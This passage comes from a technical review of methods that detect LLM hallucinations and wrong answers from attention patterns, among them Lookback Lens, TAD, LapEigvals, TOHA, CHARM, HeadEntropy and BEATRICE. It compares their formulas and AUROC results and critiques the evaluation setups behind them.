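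These figures may all be too high. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) reused the responses and annotations but made a new split to keep the training and test texts fully separate. On this split, lookback ratios had an AUROC of 0.72 on answers and 0.74 on summaries, and the best hidden-state predictor had 0.73 and 0.71. The paper also scored single tokens, which is harder than scoring longer stretches, so the split probably accounts for only part of the drop.

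Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to steer the model's writing. The model generated eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one Lookback Lens scored highest, and repeated this until the text was complete. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged accurate rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. A text-comparison model used in the same way reached 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with only 1,000 summaries for Lookback Lens.

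### Divergence from uniform attention

The lookback ratio divides the text into two blocks. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, drops even that division and measures only how concentrated each head's attention is. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a row of the attention matrix and a row that spreads its weight evenly over the same $T$ tokens:

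$$D = \sum_j \alpha_j \log \frac{\alpha_j}{1/T} = \log T - H(\alpha),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the row. Weights of 0.25 on each of four tokens give a divergence of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the weight on one token gives the maximum, $\log 4$, or 1.39. The maximum grows with the length of the text, so a head that always attends to a single token has a higher divergence in a longer text.

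Van Dijk averaged the divergence over the answer's tokens to get one number per head. The classifier was logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to zero and so selects a small set of heads. The correctness labels come from automatic matching with a reference answer or, for mathematics, with the final number.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
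| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (questions with passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The published TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

Van Dijk took the baseline scores from other papers instead of running the baselines on the same answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest baseline, a hidden-state predictor, had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.835 for the probe. On TruthfulQA, the probe scored 0.906 and the best earlier method scored 0.829, but that method was tested on answers the model had written freely, while van Dijk's models only had to choose a letter.

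The probe may get part of its signal from the length of the answer, but length alone is a much weaker predictor than the full probe. Van Dijk tested several such properties on TriviaQA, including length, and considered them close to chance or weakly reversed. Length had an AUROC of 0.36, which becomes 0.64 for a predictor that learns to score short answers higher. The full probe reached 0.858 in the same series of tests.

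The prompt is a more important source. When van Dijk computed the divergences on the prompt, before the model had written anything, the AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.871 for the answer's tokens. The probe therefore largely learns which questions the model tends to get wrong, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

Wrong answers had more extreme divergences, meaning that attention was unusually concentrated at some tokens. This partly contradicts Van Dijk's initial intuition that uncertain models spread their attention widely. The differences also varied between heads, and no simple rule such as "concentrated attention means a wrong answer" fits them. The information is not confined to a few heads. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and refitting the probe left the AUROC at 0.872, no lower than before, so the remaining heads could replace them.

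### TAD: how uncertainty passes between tokens

Lookback ratios and divergences average over an answer, so they lose the order of its tokens. TAD (Trainable Attention-based Dependency), introduced in *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), keeps some of that order. It addresses the same problem as RAUQ, which is that a model can assign a high probability to a token that follows from an earlier mistake.

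They explain the problem with a simplified model in which each token is either right or wrong and depends only on the one before it. The probability that token $i$ is right is then

$$P(R_i) = P(R_i \mid R_{i-1})\,P(R_{i-1}) + P(R_i \mid \text{not } R_{i-1})\,\big(1 - P(R_{i-1})\big),$$

where $R_i$ means that token $i$ is right. The language model's own probability corresponds to $P(R_i \mid R_{i-1})$, because the model continues as if its earlier text were correct. If that probability is 0.95, the previous token has a 0.4 chance of being right, and a token after a wrong one has a 0.1 chance of being right, the result is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.44. The 0.1 is unknown in practice, and real tokens depend on many earlier ones. RAUQ approximates this dependence with a fixed formula, while TAD learns it from data.

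TAD uses a linear regression to compute a confidence score for each token. The inputs are the token's probability and, for each of the ten tokens before it, that token's probability, its confidence score, and the attention weight on it from every head. For Llama-3.1 8B, the inputs include 10,240 attention weights. Each token's score then becomes an input for later tokens. The score for the whole answer is usually the average over its tokens.

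The labels measure how good the whole answer is. For most tasks they come from AlignScore, a model that rates how well the answer agrees with a reference text. Multiple-choice and mathematical answers are labeled right or wrong, and translations get a quality score. Every token in an answer has the same label, even if only one word is wrong.

If the regression received the previous token's true target as an input during training, it could copy that target and learn nothing about attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore train two regressions. The first uses only probabilities, and its predictions serve as the earlier tokens' confidence scores when they fit the second. For Llama-3.1 8B, a single stage of training gave a mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.238, and two stages gave 0.545.

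The tests covered eleven datasets of summaries, translations, questions and mathematics, each with 408 to 2,000 training texts. TAD had the highest mean PRR on all three models: 0.545 on Llama-3.1 8B, 0.557 on Gemma-2 9B and 0.563 on Qwen-2.5 7B. The strongest baseline was a predictor that uses hidden states on Llama (0.510) and Lookback Lens on Gemma (0.530) and Qwen (0.523). Perplexity, which needs no labels, scored between 0.331 and 0.348. TAD added about 5% to the time needed for an answer.

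It is unclear how much of this comes from attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues report a mean PRR of 0.542 with attention but without token probabilities, and 0.519 with probabilities but without attention, which would put attention's contribution at 0.026. But the 0.519 row has the same values as a row in another table, on every dataset that appears in both tables. That other row is for TAD using attention to one preceding token instead of ten, so the two rows should describe different predictors. If the figures belong to the one-token version, there is no published result for TAD without attention.

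Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced TAD's attention weights with integrated gradients. Its mean PRR on six datasets fell from 0.615 to 0.483, whereas RAUQ's performance had barely changed under the same replacement in the RAUQ study. RAUQ uses only one weight per token, while TAD learns from the pattern across a thousand heads, which integrated gradients do not seem to reproduce.

### LapEigvals: a graph reduced to its diagonal

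An attention matrix can also be treated as a graph, with a node for each token and a link wherever one token attends to another. Binkowski and colleagues suspected that errors occur when a bottleneck obstructs the flow of information through this graph. Mathematicians often study bottlenecks with the graph's Laplacian, a matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ contains the link weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of how strongly each node is connected. The eigenvalues of $L$ can reveal whether the graph has a bottleneck.

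In their method, LapEigvals, entry $i$ of $D$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens. For example, take a head with three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token receives (1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.7 on average, the second (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4, and the third 0.1. Subtracting $A$ gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 0.3 & 0 \\ -0.2 & -0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

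The mask leaves only zeros above the diagonal, so the matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −0.3, 0.3 and 0. Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The second token has the highest value because it gives itself little attention and the third token attends heavily to it.

Despite the graph terminology, LapEigvals therefore computes an attention statistic. It does not follow paths from token to token, and two heads with very different links can have the same eigenvalues if their column averages and self-attention agree. Its results test whether it helps to know how much attention each token receives, not the idea about bottlenecks.

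Binkowski and colleagues sort each head's values and keep up to 100 of the largest, without recording which token each value belongs to. A model with 1,024 heads can give 102,400 values. They reduce these to 512 with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most, and fit a logistic regression to the result. For the labels, GPT-4o-mini judges whether answers are correct on six sets of questions, some of which include passages.

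LapEigvals averaged an AUROC of 0.840 on Llama-3.1-8B and did best on five of the six datasets, all except TruthfulQA. The strongest baseline averaged 0.806, using the largest self-attention weights in each head but not the attention that tokens receive. So most of the improvement over LLM-Check's 0.54 comes from training, and the Laplacian adds another 0.03. The main comparison includes only methods based on attention, and each figure comes from a single training run.

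### TOHA: how a response attaches to its prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) introduces TOHA, a method that measures how strongly attention connects a response to its prompt. In each attention head, the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention means a short distance. TOHA sets all distances within the prompt to zero, then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The head's divergence is this total length divided by the number of response tokens.

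Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives its strongest weight, 0.6, to a prompt token, so its distance to the prompt is 0.4. The second gives at most 0.1 to any prompt token but 0.7 to the first response token, so its shortest connection is to that token, with a length of 0.3. The total is 0.7, and dividing by the two tokens gives a divergence of 0.35. If the first token's strongest weight on the prompt were only 0.1, the total would be 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the divergence would be 0.6. The second token's attention is the same in both cases, but in the second case the token that connects it to the prompt is farther from the prompt.

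This makes TOHA an attention-flow feature in the sense that it follows a chain of tokens, but it treats each head separately and doesn't trace attention across layers. Any strong link to the prompt also counts in the response's favor, even a link to an irrelevant word.

TOHA needs labelled answers to choose its heads, although Bazarova and colleagues call it training-free. They rank the heads by the difference in average divergence between hallucinated and supported responses. They then keep between one and ten of the top heads, choosing the number that gives the best AUROC on the labelled examples, and average the divergences of those heads. Their main experiments used 100 labelled examples, far fewer than a predictor with thousands of weights needs, because TOHA learns only which heads to include.

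TOHA is designed to predict whether an answer or summary is supported by the supplied text. For each dataset, the table compares its AUROC on Mistral-7B with that of the strongest of eight baselines.

| Dataset | TOHA | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
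| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| XSum (short summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71 |

TOHA does well on answers to questions and poorly on summaries, where its AUROC on Llama-2-7B was 0.56 and 0.68. A good summary has to combine and rephrase its source, so attachment to the prompt may separate supported from unsupported statements less clearly. TOHA has an advantage over several of the baselines, including perplexity and entropy, because they use no labels. SelfCheckGPT, which checks a response against newly sampled ones, also had only one extra sample in this comparison, although it normally uses 10 to 20.

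On Mistral-7B, the same four heads separated hallucinated from supported responses in all three datasets that Bazarova and colleagues checked for this, but Van Dijk found no head that the probe selected on all four datasets. The difference in targets may explain this, since a head that copies from the prompt could be useful when the task is to follow a text, but not when it is to recall trivia or solve equations. The lasso penalty could also explain it, because it tends to keep one of several heads that carry similar information and drop the rest, so an unselected head may still be informative.

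Van Dijk's probe had a higher AUROC than TOHA on HotpotQA (0.78 vs. 0.71). But van Dijk trained on far more labelled answers and used a later version of Mistral-7B, so the gap is weak evidence of which feature is better.

### CHARM: learning on the whole graph

CHARM, introduced by Frasca and colleagues, keeps the most structure from the attention maps. It builds one graph per response, with a node for every token. Two tokens are linked if at least one head gives the pair an attention weight above 0.05, and the link stores the weights from all heads in all layers. Each node stores the token's attention to itself and, in one version, its hidden state from a chosen layer.

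The classifier is a graph neural network, which updates every node by passing messages along the links:

$$h_i' = \mathrm{up}\Big(h_i,\; \sum_{j} \mathrm{msg}\big(h_i, h_j, x_{ij}, p_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the current vector of token $i$, $x_{ij}$ holds the attention weights on the link to token $j$, and $p_{ij}$ marks whether $j$ belongs to the prompt or the response. The functions "msg" and "up" are small neural networks trained on labelled examples, and an average or maximum can replace the sum. After one round, a token's vector contains information about the tokens it attends to, and after two rounds, also about the tokens those attend to. CHARM can then score each token, or average the vectors to score the whole response.

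#### What the proof covers

Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can reproduce the features of Lookback Lens as closely as desired. The construction has three steps:

1. The message from token $j$ copies the attention weights on the link into one of two slots, depending on whether $j$ is in the prompt or the response. It also adds 1 to a count for that group.
2. The sum over messages then gives, for every head, the total weight on the prompt, the total weight on the response, and the number of tokens in each.
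3. The update function divides each total by its count and forms the lookback ratio. A small neural network can approximate this calculation because the function is continuous and the text has a maximum length.

A similar argument applies to LLM-Check's attention score. The update function takes the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, and the later steps add or average the results over tokens and heads. The attention weights must stay above some minimum, because the logarithm is unbounded near zero.

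The theorem shows only that suitable network weights exist, so training may not find them, and the trained network may not work on new answers. It also covers only these two features, not LapEigvals, TOHA or TAD. For the lookback ratio, it requires a graph that keeps every link, but the experiments drop links with weights of 0.05 or less. If a head spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over a 1,000-token prompt, each weight is 0.0009, and this threshold removes every link to the prompt.

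The weak links seem to matter little. On the Natural Questions answers, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 removed 92% of the links. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score finds errors, fell only from 0.403 to 0.384.

#### Graph structure and added hidden states

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on two kinds of labels. For Natural Questions and CNN/DM, they used Chuang and colleagues' annotations of whether each token is supported by the source text. The other three datasets label whole responses as correct or not. Movies tests recall of facts, WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to, and Math tests arithmetic reasoning. The table gives the AUROC.

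| Predictor | Natural Questions | CNN/DM | Movies | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden-state predictor | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Best earlier attention method | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM with hidden states (layer 24) | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

To measure how much the graph contributed, they removed the links and trained a network on the nodes alone. On CNN/DM, the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708. On Math, where the best version of CHARM used hidden states from layer 32, it fell only from 0.817 to 0.806.

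Removing CHARM's links takes away both the message passing and all the attention weights between different tokens. Lookback Lens uses those weights but only averages them and applies logistic regression, and it scored 0.744 on CNN/DM. Most of the 0.046 that CHARM loses on CNN/DM without the links could therefore come from losing the weights, with learned message passing adding about 0.01 over Lookback Lens's simple ratio.

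Another comparison supports this reading for some datasets. Frasca and colleagues replaced the learned messages with a single fixed step that averages the self-attention of neighbouring tokens. This scored 0.786 on Movies and 0.774 on Math, while CHARM with attention only scored 0.803 and 0.765. On Natural Questions and CNN/DM, however, the fixed versions scored at most 0.668 and 0.705, below Lookback Lens, so the choice of what to average matters when the target is support.

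Adding hidden states produced the opposite pattern. It lowered the AUROC by 0.026 on Natural Questions and 0.045 on CNN/DM, barely changed it on Movies, and raised it by 0.074 on WinoBias and 0.043 on Math. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention already contains most of the useful information about support, so the network uses the extra inputs to fit accidental patterns in the training data. For correctness, hidden states can supply information that attention lacks.

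However, the two groups differ in more than the type of label. The support labels apply to single tokens written by Llama-2-7B, and the correctness labels apply to whole responses written by Mistral-7B. A cleaner test would label the same responses for both support and correctness and train a predictor on each set of labels.

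## What attention adds to other signals, and whether it holds on new data

Attention features are worth computing only if they improve on the other signals a predictor could use. The main alternatives are token probabilities, which every model produces, and hidden states, which already contain the information gathered through attention. A fair comparison uses the same answers and labels for all of them. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison and reached different conclusions. In one, attention features matched hidden states on familiar datasets and performed much better on new ones. In the other, hidden states alone did almost as well as all the signals combined.

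### How HeadEntropy measures attention

HeadEntropy measures how widely each attention head spreads its weight. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*. A later version of the paper is titled *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*.

The measure comes from the softmax function. If the score $s_j$ of token $j$ rises slightly, the attention weight $p_i$ on token $i$ changes at the rate

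$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} p_i(1-p_i) & \text{if } i = j, \\ -p_i p_j & \text{if } i \neq j. \end{cases}$$

HeadEntropy adds up the rates at which each weight responds to its own score. Because the weights sum to 1, this total is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. The result is 0 if one token gets all the weight. An even spread over $n$ tokens gives the maximum, $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.9 for ten tokens and 0.999 for 1,000. Ordinary entropy would rise from 2.3 to 6.9 between those cases, so this measure depends less on the length of the text. Unlike the lookback ratio, it ignores which tokens receive the weight. Averaging over the answer's tokens gives one number per head.

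The link to correctness is a hypothesis. Training adjusts the scores through these same derivatives, so it can disrupt a spread-out pattern more easily than a concentrated one. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that training gradually removes these unstable patterns. If a finished model still produces one, its answer may have little support in the training data.

They tested part of this on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with public copies saved at many points during training. They report that the entropy of the heads fell during training, as the hypothesis predicts. But a trend across training in one small model does not show that, within a finished model, answers with spread-out attention have less support in the training data. The derivatives also determine only part of each training update, and the rest depends on how much the model's error changes with each weight.

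Ostmeier and colleagues call their argument a motivation and "not a formal guarantee". They also concede that the argument does not fully explain why high entropy counts towards a correct answer in some heads and against it in others. If spread-out attention were simply a sign of weak support, high entropy should count against a correct answer in every head.

### HeadEntropy on familiar and new datasets

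The simplest version of HeadEntropy needs no labels. It averages the measure over all heads and treats a high average as a sign of an error. Its overall AUROC is 0.74, higher than that of LLM-Check's attention score, but it varies widely between models. The table gives averages over five datasets.

| Model | HeadEntropy without training | Best other training-free score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 (token entropy) |
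| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.773 (changes in hidden states between layers) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 (LLM-Check's attention score) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.762 (confidence the model states in words) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 (LLM-Check's attention score) |

HeadEntropy did best on the three Qwen3 models and was close to chance on Llama-3.1-8B. The heads of Llama-3.1-8B do contain useful information, since logistic regression with one input per head had an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA. Averaging the heads cancels most of that information, as it does in LLM-Check's score.

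Ostmeier and colleagues trained such predictors on one dataset and tested them both on new questions from that dataset and on other datasets.

| Input to the predictor | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Changes in hidden states between layers | 0.77 | 0.49 |

On data similar to the training data, predictors based on attention and hidden states perform equally well. On new datasets, the hidden-state predictor's performance drops about twice as much as HeadEntropy's. This may be because the hidden-state predictor has more inputs, which give it more ways to fit quirks of the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries, while the model has 1,024 attention heads.

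HeadEntropy scores 0.74 on datasets it wasn't trained on, the same as the untrained average. Training on labels from a different dataset therefore added nothing overall, although it probably helped on Llama. In the first version of the paper, which covered three datasets, predictors tested on a dataset they weren't trained on averaged 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 or 0.81 for the Qwen3 models. For Qwen3, using no training may work better than training on a different task.

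HeadEntropy partly detects how difficult the question is. When Ostmeier and colleagues computed it only on the question's tokens, before the model had written anything, the average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for hidden states. This is useful for sending hard questions to a stronger model, but it also means that much of the score does not depend on the particular answer, as van Dijk found with a similar measure.

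The way answers are labelled may also raise the predictor's scores. The labels come from exact matching with a reference answer, or from word overlap in a second set of tests, so a correct but wordy answer can count as wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's answers on HotpotQA averaged 48 tokens, even though the prompt asked for one to five words. A predictor could do well on such data partly by detecting answers that don't follow the requested format.

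Ostmeier and colleagues also took a predictor trained on the model's most likely answers and tested it on answers sampled at random. It worked as well as before on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on the medical multiple-choice questions of MedMCQA, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.54. The model's accuracy on MedMCQA fell to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the answers marked wrong were probably in the wrong format.

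### BEATRICE combines four kinds of signal

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, asked a different question, namely what each signal adds to the others. Their predictor, BEATRICE, uses four kinds of signal from the single run that produces an answer:

- the hidden states of one layer, which they chose on validation data
- five statistics of the token probabilities, including the entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens
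- the size of each layer's attention and feed-forward updates, and how far each update pushes the model towards the token it writes
- for each attention head, how much weight one part of the text gives another, and how widely that weight spreads (the parts are the passage, the question and the answer).

They trained a small neural network on each of the 15 possible combinations of these signals, then selected a few networks whose outputs worked best together on validation data.

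The main model was Qwen3.5-9B. Training used 30,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA that each require several facts. The out-of-domain tests used simpler questions from PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model answered each question once from memory and once with a passage from the dataset. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with a human's on 98 of 100 answers.

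The table gives the AUROC. "Familiar" means new questions from the three training collections.

| Signals | Familiar | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answers from memory* | | | | |
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The other three signals | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Full combination | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| *Answers with a passage* | | | | |
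| Hidden states only | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| The other three signals | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.854 | 0.891 |
| Full combination | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

The combination is always best, by a small margin. In a paired comparison on the same examples, it beat hidden states by 0.005 to 0.007 on familiar questions. On new datasets the gain was 0.006 to 0.021, and was largest on Natural Questions (0.021 from memory and 0.016 with a passage) and on TriviaQA with a passage (0.019).

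When a model answers from memory, the other three signals combined do as well as hidden states on familiar questions, consistent with the tie that Ostmeier and colleagues found. On new datasets, the three signals do worse than hidden states, the opposite of HeadEntropy's result.

### How much of the gain comes from attention

The gains in the table come from three added signals, so attention accounts for only part of them. Liu, Tang and Tung show results for the attention-only network only in a plot, and report that it does much worse than the hidden-state network. They do give figures for two older predictors that they retrained on the same answers. Lookback Lens uses only attention, and SAPLMA, a 2023 method, uses only hidden states. They also ran both on Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller Google model, and repeated the test with passages from a real Wikipedia search.

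| Model and passages | Predictor | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, from the dataset | Attention | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.814 |
| | Hidden states | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, from a search | Attention | 0.725 | 0.699 | 0.784 |
| | Hidden states | 0.813 | 0.770 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 4, from the dataset | Attention | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| | Hidden states | 0.963 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
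| Gemma 4, from a search | Attention | 0.749 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| | Hidden states | 0.782 | 0.709 | 0.739 |

On Gemma 4, the attention predictor outperforms the hidden-state predictor on two of the three datasets when the passages come from the dataset. When the passages come from a search, it no longer does, and its AUROC falls by 0.20 to 0.29. The search test is also harder because it kept answers on which the labelling prompts disagreed, but the hidden-state predictor's AUROC fell less on the same answers.

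Attention is more useful when combined with token probabilities. A network that used both beat the better of the two single-signal networks in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two settings and five test sets. The median gain was 0.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), and the largest was 6.4, for TriviaQA answered from memory. Pairs of signals that included hidden states gained almost nothing. This limits the practical value of attention, because anyone who can obtain a model's attention weights can normally obtain its hidden states too.

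Liu, Tang and Tung also replaced the attention inputs of a trained network, which uses hidden states, probabilities and attention, with their averages. For answers from memory, this changed 3.4% of the network's decisions, and the original decision was right in 57% of those cases. For answers with a passage, it changed 6.5% of decisions, and the original was right in 81% of those cases. Attention therefore improved the network's accuracy by about half a percentage point without a passage and by four points with one. These figures probably overstate its contribution, since a network trained without attention could learn to compensate. On Gemma 4, attention slightly reduced the network's accuracy for answers from memory and improved it by about two points for answers with a passage.

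As further evidence that the signals complement one another, they report that each weaker signal correctly judges between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state network gets wrong. Random guessing would do as well. They set every predictor to flag as many answers as were actually wrong, so half of the hidden-state network's mistakes are missed errors and half are false alarms. If 30% of answers are wrong and a predictor flags 30% at random, it catches 30% of the missed errors and clears 70% of the false alarms, so it corrects half of the mistakes on average. The small gains in AUROC are a better measure of what the other signals add.

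### Copying from a misleading passage

When the model is given a passage, the attention inputs mainly reflect whether its answer appears there word for word. On the familiar questions, a match is a good sign, because the passages raised the model's accuracy from 29% to 78%. On Natural Questions, the passages lowered accuracy from 43% to 33%, and 45% of the wrong answers were copied from the passage. When attention changed a decision, it helped 81% of the time on familiar questions, 67% on Natural Questions and 61% on TriviaQA.

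Attention fails mostly when the passage supports a wrong answer or doesn't support a correct one. When a wrong answer appeared in the passage, attention changed the decision in the right direction in only 11% of cases on familiar questions and in none on the other two datasets. On TriviaQA, the model often answered correctly even though the passage did not contain the answer. In those cases, when attention changed the decision, the change was wrong 96% of the time.

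This explains at least part of the drop with searched passages. A predictor that learns to use "supported by the passage" as a stand-in for "correct" works only when the passages are reliable. Attention can therefore mislead a user most when a search returns a convincing but false source.

### Why the two studies disagree

HeadEntropy tests whether attention can replace hidden states, while BEATRICE tests whether adding attention to hidden states improves confidence estimates. Both findings can be true. Two signals with equal AUROC may contain the same information, in which case combining them would not improve the estimates.

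The hidden-state predictors also differ in strength. The first HeadEntropy paper applied a linear method to the final layer. BEATRICE uses layer 17, which performed best on validation data, and a network that processes the hidden states of every token. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report an AUROC of 0.741 for hidden states a fifth of the way up the model and 0.898 at 85% of its depth. They avoid the last layers because those mostly serve to predict the next token. Some of HeadEntropy's advantage on new datasets may therefore come from comparing it with a weak hidden-state predictor.

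The new data were also further from the training data in the HeadEntropy tests than in BEATRICE's. In the HeadEntropy tests, a predictor trained only on trivia had to judge answers to medical multiple-choice questions. BEATRICE trained on three collections together, and both its training and test questions ask for a short factual answer. Its hidden-state network averaged 0.857 on the three new datasets and 0.834 on familiar questions, so there was no overall loss on new data to correct. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the two averages are only roughly comparable, but the contrast suggests that varied training data can make hidden-state predictors much less brittle. Testing this would require training both kinds of predictor on the same mixture and applying them to a very different task.

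The models also matter. Like many recent models, Qwen3.5-9B does not use full attention in every layer, and Liu, Tang and Tung's figures imply that BEATRICE had weights from only about 128 heads, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, which Ostmeier and colleagues used. But a shortage of heads cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 E4B uses full attention in only seven of its 42 layers, and attention was a stronger signal there.

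The ranking of other signals also varies between models. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to tell right answers from wrong ones, using either hidden states or statistics of the provisional next-token probabilities at each layer. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 2 13B, the probability statistics were 78% accurate and hidden states were 68% accurate. On Qwen 2.5 7B, hidden states were more accurate, with 78% against 75%. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of which signal is best in general.

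### How far the text alone goes

Zhang and colleagues found that the text alone can reveal many of BERT's errors. Liu, Tang and Tung tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with classifiers that were given only the question, the answer and any passage. One used word counts, with more weight on rare words. Another was a fine-tuned language model with 110 million parameters. The table gives their AUROC for answers with a passage.

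| Predictor | Familiar | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| BEATRICE | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

Word counts alone come within about 0.03 of BEATRICE on familiar questions. They beat Lookback Lens on those questions (0.851) and on Natural Questions (0.777), but not on PopQA or TriviaQA. Internal signals matter much more on new datasets, where BEATRICE leads word counts by 0.08 to 0.12. For answers from memory, the fine-tuned model was only 0.008 behind BEATRICE on familiar questions, but up to 0.109 behind on new ones.

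Differences between the collections explain part of the high scores on familiar questions. When given a passage, the model got 49% of MuSiQue questions wrong, but only 11% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 7% of HotpotQA questions. A score that only ranked the three collections by difficulty would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each collection, BEATRICE's AUROC was 0.87, 0.95 and 0.83, so its scores clearly reflect more than which collection a question came from.

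In some benchmarks, the text alone is enough to distinguish correct answers from false ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined six collections and found that four put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of word use reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model. They also tested 22 detection methods on the two collections in which the model writes freely. On HaluBench, only two methods reliably beat chance, both trained on hidden states. None did on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents.

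The RAGTruth result probably reflects the small amount of data, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses and tested on 100. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained on RAGTruth's own training split and reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 even on summaries, the hardest type of task. Its predictor used the hidden states of a second model that only read the finished responses. AUROC fell by no more than about 0.02 when the training data excluded responses from the model under test. For answers based on a document, a hidden-state predictor may therefore largely be checking the text against its source, which a second model can also do, rather than detecting the original model's own uncertainty.

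### Labels and length

Liu, Tang and Tung cite a re-evaluation, *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), as a warning that detectors based on a single signal are brittle. Janiak and colleagues compared two ways of labelling answers. The usual one, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference answer. The other has GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answer is correct. Three people checked 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o-mini far more often than with ROUGE.

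For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the labels came from the model's judgments instead of ROUGE. ROUGE gives lower scores to long answers even when they are right, so a confidence score that tracks length looks better than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, perplexity did slightly better on average with the new labels.

Under the better labels, wrong answers also tended to be longer, so length is a real but crude signal. Averaged over three datasets, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for perplexity. Length therefore worked better than perplexity on Mistral.

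The re-evaluation mostly covers training-free scores based on probabilities, repeated sampling or hidden states. It includes no predictor trained on attention, so it supports Liu, Tang and Tung's warning less strongly than their citation suggests. Its lesson about controls still applies to attention, because the number of tokens directly affects most attention statistics.

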